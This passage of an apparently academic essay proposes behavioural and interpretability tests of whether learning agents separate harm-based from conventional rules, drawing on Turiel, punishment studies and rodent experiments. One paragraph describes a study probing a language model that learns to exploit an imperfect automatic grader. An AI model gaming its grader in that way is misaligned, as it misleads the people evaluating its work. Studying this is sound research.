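Only the concerned bystander imposes a higher fine when the victim loses more. But it also triples its fine when the act becomes twice as common, on the assumption that each fine then prevents twice as many harms. A higher fine for a common harm than for a rare one may therefore reflect only how common each act is. The experimenter has to vary the victim's loss, the frequency of the act and the chance of detection independently.

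A frozen test with unfamiliar berries would help show whether agents base fines on harm. When an agent first sees somebody eat a new kind of berry, it cannot know how common the act is or how often offenders escape, but it can still base its first fine on how much the victim visibly loses. The test works only if larger harms were neither more common nor harder to detect during training. Otherwise, the agent could have learned to treat the size of the harm as a sign of how common the act is or how often offenders escape.

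A bystander that never fines anyone would be hard to interpret. A fine prevents future violations, not present ones, so the agent may have as much trouble learning that fines work as Köster and colleagues' agents had learning which berry was poisonous.

### Rare detection calls for harsher punishment

An enforcer that wants to prevent violations doubles its fine when the chance of catching the offender halves. A forbidden berry is worth 4 − pF to a selfish eater, where p is the chance of punishment and F is the fine, so the eater has no incentive to eat it once the fine reaches 4/p. The victim's loss affects this threshold only if the eater cares about victims. A more harmful act then needs a smaller fine, because concern for the victim already gives the eater some reason not to act.

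| Chance of punishment | Fine that deters a selfish eater | Fine that deters a 20-point harm by an eater with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 20 |

Fare-dodging is an example. If inspectors check one passenger in twenty, the fine has to be at least twenty times the fare to deter someone who cares only about money, even though a single unpaid ride does very little harm.

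In the berry world, deterrence could even require harsher punishment for harmless violations than for harmful ones, because a victim's flash makes harm easier to notice. Suppose enforcers catch 80 percent of harmful violations but only 20 percent of harmless ones. To deter selfish eaters with an expected fine of 4 for either act, they should fine the harmful act 5 and the harmless one 20, as if they took the arbitrary rule four times as seriously. If offenders could hide their harmful acts, the fines might be reversed, and a purely strategic enforcer would seem to punish in proportion to moral seriousness.

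### Who sets the severity in existing experiments

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that successfully manage a shared resource tend to use graduated sanctions, which *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes as penalties that become more severe with the seriousness of the offence. In artificial systems, the designers usually set the grades. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a ladder for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, from warnings through rate limits and suspension to bans. Some of these agents are stateless (they carry no memory from one session to the next), so the sanctions also have to limit the damage agents can do when deterrence fails.

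*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tests a limit of $30 per round on what a dominant language-model agent may take from a common pool, and compares this limit to a graduated sanction. When GPT-5 had the dominant role, the pool collapsed within two to four rounds without the limit and lasted all 12 rounds with it. But the limit prevents overuse without punishing anyone, so it doesn't measure how seriously the agents take an offence.

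*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of reward-trained agents. Each agent has a separate network that learns which actions by another agent would most reduce the first agent's reward. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the agent treats an action as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The penalty is a fixed maximum multiplied by the action's probability and divided by the highest probability the network gives to any action. The punisher loses as much as the offender.

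The resulting fines were roughly proportionate. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, contributing nothing drew the full fine, contributing 0.1 drew 79 percent of it, contributing 0.2 drew 70 percent, and contributing fully drew no fine. In a hunting game, hunting a hare alone instead of cooperating to catch a stag drew 36 percent of the full fine. Versions of this act with extra payoff reductions of 0.2 and 0.3 points drew 54.3 and 100 percent.

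However, the researchers' formula set the size of each fine, and the agents only learned to estimate the harm that went into it. That harm was the punisher's own loss, so the punisher was a victim and not a bystander. Because the formula compares each action with the worst one available, an action that the network ranks as the worst receives the full fine even if it does very little damage. Tang and colleagues chose the maximum fine to cancel out the offender's gain. In Coins, it is 1.1 points, just above what a player gains by taking the other's coin and well below what the victim loses.

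Tang and colleagues describe their method as punishing frequent defections more harshly. In their formulas, however, frequency affects only the chance of punishment, which falls if earlier punishments have not reduced the defections. A persistent offender is therefore more likely to escape punishment, whereas a graduated system would usually punish it more severely. Replacing the trained network with a random one reduced the total reward in Coins from 24.6 to 0.01, so it clearly mattered which acts the agents punished. But the researchers did not compare the graded fine with a fixed one, so the results do not show that grading helped.

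Some language-model agents have chosen how much to punish. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a game in which they contributed to a common fund. Agents that joined an institution with sanctions received 20 extra tokens per round, and each token they spent could take 3 from another member or give it 1. In a similar experiment with people, the ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66. Among the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, it ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. These models preferred rewarding to punishing, but the ratio does not show whether they punished the worst free-riders most.

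Agents that choose their own amounts may also fail to adjust them to what happens in the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four models from the older Qwen 2.5 family play a similar game and compared them with people. People contributed less as the rounds went on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs about the other players during a game. Such a model is unlikely to work out from experience how heavily it needs to punish.

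The instructions can also influence how severe a punishment an agent chooses. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), each agent chooses which players to punish and how much to spend on each. The prompt tells it to decide whether punishment is "a worthwhile strategy to enforce cooperation". An agent that follows this instruction will be thinking about deterrence, regardless of how it would otherwise have judged the offence.

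A language model may regard an act as serious even if it spends nothing to punish it. *Internal vs. External* (2026) let agents deliberate about the rules for their own society. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another, although in one environment an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. They instead proposed penalties that the simulation or an overseer would impose.

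### Matching severity before the other tests

The severity of punishment alone cannot separate moral from conventional rules, even when agents choose it freely. The concerned bystander in the worked example does not punish a harm of 10 points, so by this measure a small harm looks the same as the breach of an arbitrary rule. People's ratings of the two kinds of act also overlap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study of seven societies in which people judged harmful acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away.

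If agents set higher fines when the victim loses more, with everything else held constant, this strengthens the evidence from the other measures. The authority test mainly shows whether an agent refrains from harm itself. A graded fine shows whether it will give up some of its own reward to punish a harm that one stranger does to another, which is closer to what Turiel asked children to judge.

The other tests also have to control severity, for the reason Fitton and Dowker's result suggests. Suppose the simple selfish learner from the authority test has a β of 0.3 and a 50 percent chance of punishment during training. If the punishment is 70 points for breaking the harm rule and 35 for breaking the arbitrary rule, the learner values the harmful berry at −31 and the harmless one at −13.5. After punishment ends, it first tries the harmless berry after about 58 encounters on average, but the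 harmful one only after about 11,000. In an experiment of ordinary length, it would seem to have a strong moral objection to harm, although it does not care about victims.

This difference disappears when the penalty is 35 points for both rules, much as it did among the children Fitton and Dowker studied. An agent with a w of 0.3 should still distinguish the rules once it has learned that punishment has ended.

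## Harm-based reasons tested by changing who is hurt

Turiel's interviewer also asks why an act is wrong. An agent without language cannot answer, and no behavioural test fully replaces a stated reason, but an experimenter can find out whether the agent's behaviour depends on the harm by changing the harm and keeping the punishment the same. An agent that leaves a berry alone because eating it hurts somebody should then behave differently, while one that is only avoiding punishment should behave as before.

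### Four ways to separate harm from punishment

In the home group, eating a black berry takes 20 points from the nearest agent and also brings a 50 percent chance of punishment. An experimenter could separate the two in four ways:

- Make the victim immune. The nearest agent wears a shield and loses nothing when somebody eats a black berry, but the enforcers go on punishing the eater.
- Remove the victim. Nobody loses points, but the rule and the enforcers stay.
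- Make a harmless act harmful. Green berries, which no rule covers, start to take 20 points from the nearest agent, as in the generality test but without a move to another group.
- Introduce a new harmful act. The agents find a lever that they have never seen before. Pulling it brings 4 points and takes 20 from another agent, and nobody punishes it.

Both kinds of agent should refuse black berries worth the usual 4 points while the enforcers are active. As in the authority test, the better measure is how valuable a berry has to be before the agent accepts it. By the value formula, the agent accepts a berry worth more than 35p + wH. The experimenter could show a berry's value by its size and train agents on many sizes, so that they can respond to a new value at once.

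| Situation | Chance of punishment | Sanction-tracking agent (w = 0) gives in above | Harm-tracking agent (w = 0.3) gives in above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black berry, ordinary victim | 0.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Black berry, immune victim | 0.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Black berry, no victim | 0.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Green berry, still harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green berry, now harmful | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| New harmful lever | 0 | 0 | 6 |

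The sanction-tracking agent responds only to the chance of punishment. The harm-tracking agent responds to that too, but it also needs 6 more points to choose an action that will hurt somebody. At the usual 4 points, the harm-tracking agent should refuse the harmful green berry and the lever, while the sanction-tracking agent should choose both.

The chance of punishment has to stay the same in every condition. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.33 when the victim wore a shield, a selfish agent would also break the rule for about 6 points less and would seem to care about victims. Learning enforcers might well become less strict about offences that hurt nobody, so scripted enforcers that punish half of all violations would be safer. The victims should be unable to fire, because removing a victim that can retaliate also removes a source of punishment.

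An agent might react to the shield just because it is unfamiliar. To prevent this, the experimenter could use two kinds of shield during training, one that works and one that doesn't, and let the agents learn which is which from other harmful acts. A harm-tracking agent should then give in sooner only when the victim wears the working kind.

Removing the victim is difficult because the berry takes points from the nearest agent, so an enforcer standing nearby would become the new victim unless the experimenter made it immune. The scene would also look different with one agent fewer. Rat researchers have dealt with this by using a toy. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) reviews an experiment in which a rat could choose food for itself alone or for itself and a neighbour. Rats chose the shared reward more often when the neighbour was a real rat, but not when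 it was a toy. In the berry world, a dummy that looks like an agent but has no points to lose would serve the same purpose.

In their review, Charron and colleagues also describe an experiment that resembles the black berry. One lever gave a rat food and shocked its neighbour, and another gave food without a shock. Rats shifted towards the harmless lever, but less so when the harmful one gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. As with the agents in the table, a larger reward could offset their reluctance to do harm. Charron and colleagues call for more replication because the task is still new.

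An agent learns that a harmless act has become harmful much faster than it learns the reverse. With a β of 0.3, a w of 0.3 and nobody punishing anything, the simple learner from the authority test values green berries at 4 points. Once they become harmful, each one is worth −2, and the learner's estimate falls below zero after 11 meals, which take about 18 encounters. If black berries become harmless instead, the learner needs 17 meals, which take about 775 encounters because it so rarely tries the berry. Forced exposure solves most of this problem. After 50 forced meals with an ordinary victim, the learner needs only four more meals, which take about 10 encounters, to discover that a shielded victim loses nothing.

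The new lever is useful because the agent has no habits about it. But an agent that knows nothing about the lever cannot avoid it out of concern for anyone, so the experimenter should first let it watch somebody else pull the lever and see the victim flash. An agent that learns only from its own actions will still have to pull the lever itself. The experiment also needs a second, harmless lever for comparison, since some agents may avoid anything new. Neither lever should look like a black berry, or the agent may expect punishment for pulling it.

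### A tall fruit-picker and a short one

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* reports the closest published experiment, which concerns helping rather than harming. The paper gives the example of someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date and stops as soon as the date leaves, whereas a sincere volunteer would put up with more before stopping.

The researchers built a world with two agents and two kinds of fruit, which grow on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach all the fruit and gets the same reward from either kind, but it cannot tell red from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It cannot tell trees from shrubs, and it can pick fruit only from shrubs, where 30 percent of its attempts succeed. The short agent therefore needs help getting fruit from the trees, and it has to show the tall agent which fruit is yellow. The researchers counted a helping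 event when the short agent tried and failed to grasp a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

To make helping a greater sacrifice, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit at the bottom of the map and the yellow fruit at the top. The tall agent finds nothing to eat while it crosses. The agents trained with deserts of size 0 and every odd size from 1 to 15. The tests used even sizes from 0 to 20, so all but 0 were new to the agents, and the largest were bigger than any in training. The network's weights were frozen during the tests, but its memory let the agent adjust its behaviour to the desert it found.

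The tall agent's concern for the short one came from a term in its reward:

r′_tall = r_tall − β × max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

Here r_tall is the reward from fruit at the current step, and r̃ is a running total of an agent's rewards, which shrinks by 2.5 percent at every step. At each step, the tall agent loses β points for every point by which its running total exceeds the short agent's, and it loses nothing when it is behind. This β is unrelated to the learner's β above. Economists call a dislike of being ahead "advantageous inequity aversion". The researchers trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The short agents were purely selfish.

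The agents helped less as the desert grew, and helping fell least in those with the most inequity aversion. Agent A consistently helped more than Agent B in the larger deserts, and Agent C stopped helping altogether in them. This is the predicted order, but it is modest evidence because there was only one agent per setting, and three agents would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

The researchers had not yet made their planned comparison with a morally neutral behaviour, so Agent A may keep helping only because it is inflexible. One could add an errand across the same desert that earns the tall agent a fixed bonus and benefits nobody else. If Agent A kept running the errand long after it stopped being worthwhile, its persistence in helping would be weak evidence that it helps for moral reasons.

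They also doubt that their agents would pass the test of removing the victim, because the tall agents would be unlikely to understand that the short agent had disappeared and act differently. Nobody has run this test. Helping events can't happen without a short agent, so the experimenter would have to count how often the tall agent picks fruit and drops it uneaten. The nearest equivalent of an immune victim would be a short agent that can reach and grasp everything. A tall agent that responds to its partner's need should stop dropping uneaten fruit in both cases.

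Inequity aversion also differs from concern about harm. A tall agent that is behind has no reason to mind if the short agent loses a few points. When it is ahead, it can close the gap by eating less, which helps nobody, and the formula gives it a strong incentive to do so. Suppose the two are level, the tall agent eats one fruit worth 1 point, and neither eats again. The later deductions then add up to 30 points for Agent A and 10 for Agent C, before discounting. Even Agent C therefore had good reason not to get ahead, although it did not help when the desert was wide. An experimenter should record how much the tall agent eats as well as how often it helps, and should include victims who are already better off than the agent. An agent with a fixed weight on others' losses should spare these victims too, but one with only this kind of inequity aversion has no reason to.

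### Whether former victims behave differently

In these agents, the designer decides how much another's loss matters, whereas Turiel thought that children work out for themselves that hurting people is wrong. In a 1983 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a nursery school child who pushes another off a swing and hits him. A child who sees this does not need to be told that it is wrong. The child connects the victim's pain with pain of their own and considers why the offender did it. The child can also compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and conclude that people ought not to hit each other. Turiel adds that the experience is more direct and vivid when the child is the victim.

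According to the encyclopedia, this account leaves two gaps. It does not explain why the child prefers that others not get hurt, or how the child gets from that preference to a judgement about what people ought to do. In the berry world, the designer fills the first gap by supplying the preference as the other-regarding weight. The account still suggests an experiment comparing agents that have been victims with agents that have not.

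The test would need three populations of agents, none of which can eat black berries at first. Agents in the first population, the former victims, lose 20 points whenever a neighbour eats one. Those in the second, the onlookers, see other agents flash and slow down but never lose points themselves. Those in the third lose as many points as the former victims, at the same moments, but from hailstones. All three populations then get their first chance to eat blackberries, without being punished for it. Turiel's account predicts that former victims will refuse most often. Agents hit by hail should also refuse more often than onlookers, because they have lost points themselves and can connect that experience with what they see happening to others.

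For the agents described so far, none of this should matter in the long run. A victim's loss already lowers these agents' own reward, so they learn about the harm without having to estimate it. The comparison becomes informative only if the agent has to estimate the victim's loss from what it sees. A designer could add a small network that learns from the agent's own history what a loss looks like, including the flash and the slower movement. The network would then estimate other agents' losses, and the agent's reward would fall by w times the estimated loss. If the agent had never lost anything, the network would have no examples to learn from and could not recognise a neighbour's flash as a sign of loss.

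Former victims may also avoid black berries for a selfish reason. They have repeatedly lost 20 points just after seeing somebody eat one, so the colour itself may put them off. If a former victim refuses a black berry even when its neighbour is immune, it is probably avoiding the colour. If it eats that berry but refuses to pull the new, harmful lever, it is responding to the harm.

Rodent researchers have made a similar comparison. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, rats that had received foot shocks froze while they watched another rat receive them. Rats without that experience froze less, and not significantly more than before the shocks began. *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition* reports that mice froze when another mouse was shocked only if they had received similar shocks in a different enclosure 24 hours earlier. They did not freeze during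 their first two minutes in the new enclosure, so the place alone had not frightened them. But Jeon and colleagues, who used stronger and more frequent shocks, found that inexperienced mice froze too. Having been shocked may therefore only lower the amount of distress an observer needs to see before it freezes.

Rats also freeze when they are afraid for themselves. A rat that has been shocked may have learned that another rat's squeals mean danger, which would make it more like a sanction-tracking agent than a harm-tracking one. A test on agents should therefore measure whether they give up points to spare a victim, not just whether they react to one.

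### Spitting at a dinner party

A dispute about disgust shows what can go wrong when the experimenter decides which acts are harmful. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that people treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong emotion, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Harmful acts upset people, which would explain Turiel's results. If he is right, people should also treat rules against disgusting acts as independent of authority.

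Nichols tested this by asking participants about ordinary moral and conventional offences, and about Bill, who spits in his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking it. When asked whether it would be OK for Bill to spit if the hosts had said that anyone could, participants answered much as they did about hitting, but they gave disgust rather than harm as their reason. In a second experiment, participants whose questionnaire answers showed that they were easily disgusted rated the disgusting acts as more serious and were less likely to think that the hosts' permission made a difference.

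Nichols had assumed that Bill's spitting was harmless and had not asked the participants. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron did ask when they repeated the experiment in 2009, and 71 percent answered that the spitting had negatively affected the other guests. These participants were also more likely to say that Bill should not spit even with the hosts' permission. The researchers then moved the disgust questionnaire to two weeks before the story, in case judging Bill had influenced people's answers to it, and the link with disgust disappeared. Only the amount of harm people saw in the act was related to whether they thought it would be wrong without a norm against it, or in a country that accepted it. According to Royzman et al. (2011), the earlier work showed that harm was a better predictor than negative emotion of whether people moralised two supposedly harmless acts, spitting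 at the table and sibling incest.

This is a strong reply to Nichols, but people's reports of harm are not entirely reliable either. In three experiments, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found that participants presumed that taboo acts harmed others even when the description said they did not. Anger predicted this presumption, but disgust did not. When participants had to keep another task in mind, they stopped presuming symbolic harm but were just as angry. Some people may therefore condemn an act first and find a victim afterwards, which could partly explain the correlation that Royzman and his colleagues found. With agents, the experimenter can determine which comes first by changing the harm and observing whether avoidance changes in response.

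An experimenter can also make Nichols's mistake with agents, by treating purple berries as harmless because they take no points from anyone. If purple is forbidden, eating it attracts fire, and some shots may hit the wrong agent. If one violation in ten led to a stray hit, each violation would take an average of 3.5 points from bystanders. An agent that cared about others would then have a reason to obey a rule that its designer considered arbitrary. This harm exists only while there is a rule to enforce, whereas the harm from a black berry is intrinsic to eating it. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent that eats a black berry while the victim is off-screen may not know that there is a victim.

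The experimenter should therefore measure both what others lose and what the agent has learned about that loss. To measure the loss, the experimenter can replay the same moment many times with and without the act and compare everyone's later rewards. This is close to the comparison Turiel thought children make in their heads. Repeating the test in a group without the rule shows how much of the harm depends on the rule. To measure what the agent has learned, the experimenter can use its value estimate, a forecast of its own future reward that many agents, including the fruit-pickers, produce. If nobody punishes the eater and the victim's loss comes a few steps after the meal, the estimate of an agent with a w of 0.3 during those steps should be about 6 points lower for a black berry than for a harmless one. A selfish agent's estimate should be the same for both.

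### Looking for the victim inside the network

When punishment is possible, a single value estimate cannot show why the agent expects a loss. A forecast of −6 might reflect a victim's loss of 20 points weighted at w = 0.3, or a 17 percent chance of losing 35 points to an enforcer. The experimenter has to examine the network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers as it runs, to tell these apart.

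The usual tool is a probe, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes as a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some feature of the environment from a network's activations. For a berry agent, one probe could predict how many points the nearest agent is about to lose, and another whether the agent itself is about to be punished. The training examples must include harm without punishment and punishment without harm, because otherwise both probes could learn the same signal.

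*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a similar pair of probes on a language model that learns to write programs. One tracks the model's assessment of whether a program is correct, and the other tracks its prediction of the score from an imperfect automatic grader. Throughout training, the paper applies both probes to a fixed set of programs, including some that exploit the grader to get a good score. A berry experiment could likewise show an agent the same recorded scenes at every stage of training, which might reveal whether the agent learns about victims before it learns about enforcers.

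However, a network can contain information it does not use. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about probes in general. A selfish agent might track its neighbours' losses because a slowed neighbour is easier to beat to the next berry. The experimenter therefore has to alter the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted from the agent's activations where it would later move and in which direction it would push each box. These probes far outperformed probes that saw only the board, so the agent must have worked out much of this itself. The researchers then added the probes' vectors to the activations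 to make the agent take a longer route than usual. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90 to 99 percent of levels when they redirected the agent, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random vectors of similar size. When they redirected a box, it worked in 56 to 81 percent of levels, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random vectors.

The agent was model-free, so the result also qualifies the assumption about such agents behind the devaluation test. Training that only rewards good actions can still produce a network that predicts the consequences of its actions. We don't know whether it would do so in the berry world, where an agent can do well by simply reacting to colours. Sokoban, by contrast, requires planning because one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

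If the berry agents do represent the two losses separately, editing each one should change the berry value at which they give in:

| Edit to the network before it acts | Selfish agent gives in above | Agent with w = 0.3 gives in above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Erase the expected loss to the victim | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Erase the expected punishment | 0 | 6 |

The edits need their own controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that an edit should change the intended information without damaging the rest, and that the results should differ from those obtained with no edit, a random edit or an edit to the wrong target. In the berry world, a suitable wrong target would be the agent's own later loss from poison. The game should also continue after each edit, because changing one action alters what the other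 agents do next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* regenerates later play for this reason.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a comparable separation in language models, with one direction in the activations for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction made models refuse without changing their assessment of the harm. Training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The parallel is imperfect because refusal is the model's own action, not a punishment it expects.

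Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, come closer to Turiel's contrast. They looked in the activations of 14 models for directions that correspond to five kinds of moral concern, including care and fairness. As a control, they used violations of social norms, citing Turiel for the distinction between these and moral violations. They found each direction by subtracting the average activation for one kind of story from the average for another. The directions were distinct, and adding them to the activations shifted the models' moral judgements in predictable ways. But they did not vary what happened to a victim or who got punished.

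An experiment on rats is closer in design to what the berry agents need. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found neurons that responded both when a rat felt pain from a laser and when it watched another rat receive shocks. Most of these neurons did not respond to a sound that the rat had learned to fear. A decoder, much like a probe, trained to read the strength of another rat's shocks from these neurons could also read the strength of the rat's own pain. When the researchers deactivated the anterior cingulate cortex, rats froze less when another rat was shocked but just as much at the sound. This makes it less likely that the rats were only afraid for themselves, although freezing isn't the same as sparing a victim.

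A berry agent could fail this kind of test even if its behaviour tracks harm. If eating black berries has always led to the same mixture of punishment and loss to a victim, the network may have learned only that black berries are worth −19.5, without representing the punishment and the loss separately. The probe for the victim's loss would then find nothing, even if the agent's w were 0.3. Such an agent would stop refusing the berry only after eating it enough times beside a shielded neighbour with nobody punishing it. Training with shields, dummies and unpunished harms from the start would encourage separate representations of the two.

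## What cannot be tested without language

Every experiment proposed so far replaces a question with an event. The interviewer asks a child to suppose that the teacher allows hitting, while the experimenter changes the marking scheme and watches what the agents do. Something goes missing in each replacement:

| What the interviewer asks | Nearest behavioural measure | What the measure leaves out |
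|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do that? | Whether the agent avoids the act or punishes others for it | The verdict, which people can hold without acting on it |
| What if there were no rule? | Avoidance after the rule has ended | A judgement about a change that never happens |
| What if the teacher allowed it? | Avoidance after the marking scheme changes | Whether the teacher has the right to allow it |
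| What about another country, or long ago? | Behaviour after a move to another group | Judgements about places and times the agent will never experience |
| How bad is it? | The fine the agent chooses | Badness apart from what the fine achieves and what it costs |
| Why is it wrong? | Whether behaviour changes when the harm does | A reason that other people can accept or dispute |

### Verdicts without action

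*Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) summarises a theory by Cecilia Heyes that divides people's psychology of norms into compliance (acting in ways that win approval), enforcement (reacting favourably or unfavourably to what others do) and commentary (using words such as "ought" to say what is appropriate). The berry agents can comply and enforce, but they cannot take Turiel's interview because it consists entirely of commentary.

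Whether an agent avoids an act is weak evidence of whether it judges the act wrong. People avoid eating soap without thinking it immoral, and a thief can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong. In the value formula, a berry worth −2 because it hurts a neighbour leads to the same choice as one worth −2 because it is poisonous. Someone who calls an act wrong also implies that other people ought not to do it, and the formula has no term for what others ought to do.

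A sanction comes closer because it responds to someone else's conduct. But a person can think an act is wrong and also think it isn't their place to punish it. People's verdicts also often depend on whether the offender meant harm, and it is unclear what would count as meaning harm in an agent that has only learned which berries bring reward. An experimenter could compare agents that walk towards a victim before eating a black berry with agents that happen to be near a victim when they eat one, but that would test for a pattern of movement that usually goes with intention in people.

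### Imagining a change and living through one

The closest thing to a hypothetical question would be to show a frozen network a doctored image in which the flag for a forbidden colour is down, and read its value estimate. The world stays the same, but the network processes the doctored image exactly as it would a real one. A child who answers a question about an imaginary school still knows that her own school forbids hitting. The berry agent cannot treat one scene as real and another as imaginary, so the experimenter has given it false information instead of asking it to imagine something.

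Agents that plan ahead are a better case, since they work out the consequences of actions they never take. But they normally vary only their own next action and keep the rules fixed. To answer Turiel's question, such an agent would have to run its model of the world with the rule removed while still applying the rule to its actual choices.

The verbal and behavioural measures can also disagree in people. An office worker may say that pajamas would be fine if the boss allowed them, but keep wearing a suit after the boss does. By the authority-independence score, this looks like a moral objection to pajamas, but the worker may be embarrassed, used to suits or unsure that the boss is serious. The hypothetical question excludes all these complications by stipulation, but they can still affect behaviour when the rule actually changes.

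### Power and the right to permit

In the berry world, whoever controls the marking scheme has authority only in the sense of deciding which acts are punished. People distinguish that kind of power from a right to be obeyed. A robber with a gun can make someone hand over a wallet, but few would say the victim had a duty to do so.

An experimenter could test for a small part of this distinction by adding a rogue enforcer that fires at anyone who eats a yellow berry, which the scheme never marks. Every sensible agent should avoid yellow berries when the rogue is near, so the experimenter would measure whether agents also punish one another for eating them, provided that punishing loses an agent little reward and earns no bonus under either rule. If agents punished violations of the marked rules but never the eating of yellow berries, they would be treating the rogue as a danger and the scheme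 as a source of rules. But they might only have learned which rules the rest of the group enforces, much as the agents in *Normative Modules* learned which institution their community followed, and a group can obey an authority that has no right to be obeyed.

There is a similar gap on the moral side. A child who rejects a school's policy of allowing hitting is denying that the school's permission makes hitting acceptable. An agent with an other-regarding weight of 0.3 will leave black berries alone after the scheme changes, but so would a person who considered the permission valid and just disliked hurting people. This behaviour therefore doesn't show that the agent rejects the permission.

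### Reasons and sensitivity to harm

The tests that shield or remove the victim can show that an agent's behaviour depends on the victim's loss, but not that the agent can give harm as a reason. A person who gives harm as a reason is claiming that it should matter to the listener too, and the listener can reply that the victim agreed to it or started the fight. An experimenter can change the behaviour of an agent without language by changing what happens to the agent, but cannot argue with it in this way.

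Justifications can also appeal to things that a loss of points does not represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two studies in which Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, including whether the acts harmed anyone. Participants gave the moral pattern of criterion judgements for many acts that they considered harmless. If these answers express moral judgements, a design that equates moral rules with harm rules misses part of morality. Turiel's school would dispute that, but the berry experiments cannot help settle the dispute because their design assumes that moral rules are harm rules.

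### Whether the interview is a clean standard

*Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) gives a reason to doubt that the interview, so far the standard for judging behavioural tests, measures only moral judgement. Driving on the left in the United States is dangerous only because everybody else drives on the right. To see that it would be harmless under another rule, a person has to set aside the rule they live with. The researchers suspected that some people do this less readily than others, and that these people would treat breaches of convention as universally wrong.

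Researchers gave 572 American adults several short stories and asked whether each act would be wrong in a country where everyone had decided together that it was OK. The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

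| Act | Participants who said it would still be wrong | Correlation with puzzle score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a different muffin for breakfast | 1.0% | None |
| Wearing pajamas to the office | 19.6% | −0.14 |
| An adult brother and sister kissing passionately | 64.3% | −0.17 |
| Keeping the cash from a rich person's lost wallet | 64.5% | −0.06, not significant |
| Selling fake concert tickets | 84.4% | 0.00 |

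Participants who solved more puzzles were less likely to call the pajamas and the kissing wrong in the other country, but no less likely to call the fraud wrong. For pajamas, the odds of a "wrong" response were about 29 percent lower for each additional correct answer, after the researchers controlled for age, sex, politics and attention to bodily feelings. The pattern also held when they controlled for how wrong participants thought the acts were at home.

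Royzman and colleagues interpret this as a difference in people's ability or willingness to imagine other rules. But they measured reflection and did not test hypothetical reasoning directly. A participant who hurried through the survey might have missed the word "suppose" and also got the puzzles wrong. The correlation is also weak, at −0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in answers. In a second study with 126 people, the result for kissing was replicated, but the result for pajamas was not significant. The researchers go much further in suggesting that limited cognitive ability may explain why Haidt's poorer participants treated harmless taboos as moral matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia recommends scepticism about this, because Royzman and colleagues did not compare richer and poorer participants themselves.

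Even on the cautious reading, some answers that look moral may come from people who did not carry out the thought experiment. The percentages also raise another problem for the task, because participants were about as likely to say that a kiss between consenting adults was wrong everywhere as to say the same of keeping a stranger's money, and nearly one in six thought fraud would not be wrong in a country that had approved it.

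People can also answer strategically. Prisoners may have good reason to condemn everything a psychologist asks about, which could explain why psychopathic offenders in some studies treated all rules alike. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 prisoners with a forced-choice version of the task designed to discourage strategic answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did on it. Behavioural tests of a berry agent avoid this problem because the agent has no motive to impress the tester.

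A mismatch between an agent's behaviour and the typical child's answers may partly reflect what the interview demands besides moral judgement. The sensible comparison is with the whole distribution of human answers, including the fifth of adults who rejected pajamas everywhere.

### Judgements that people cannot defend

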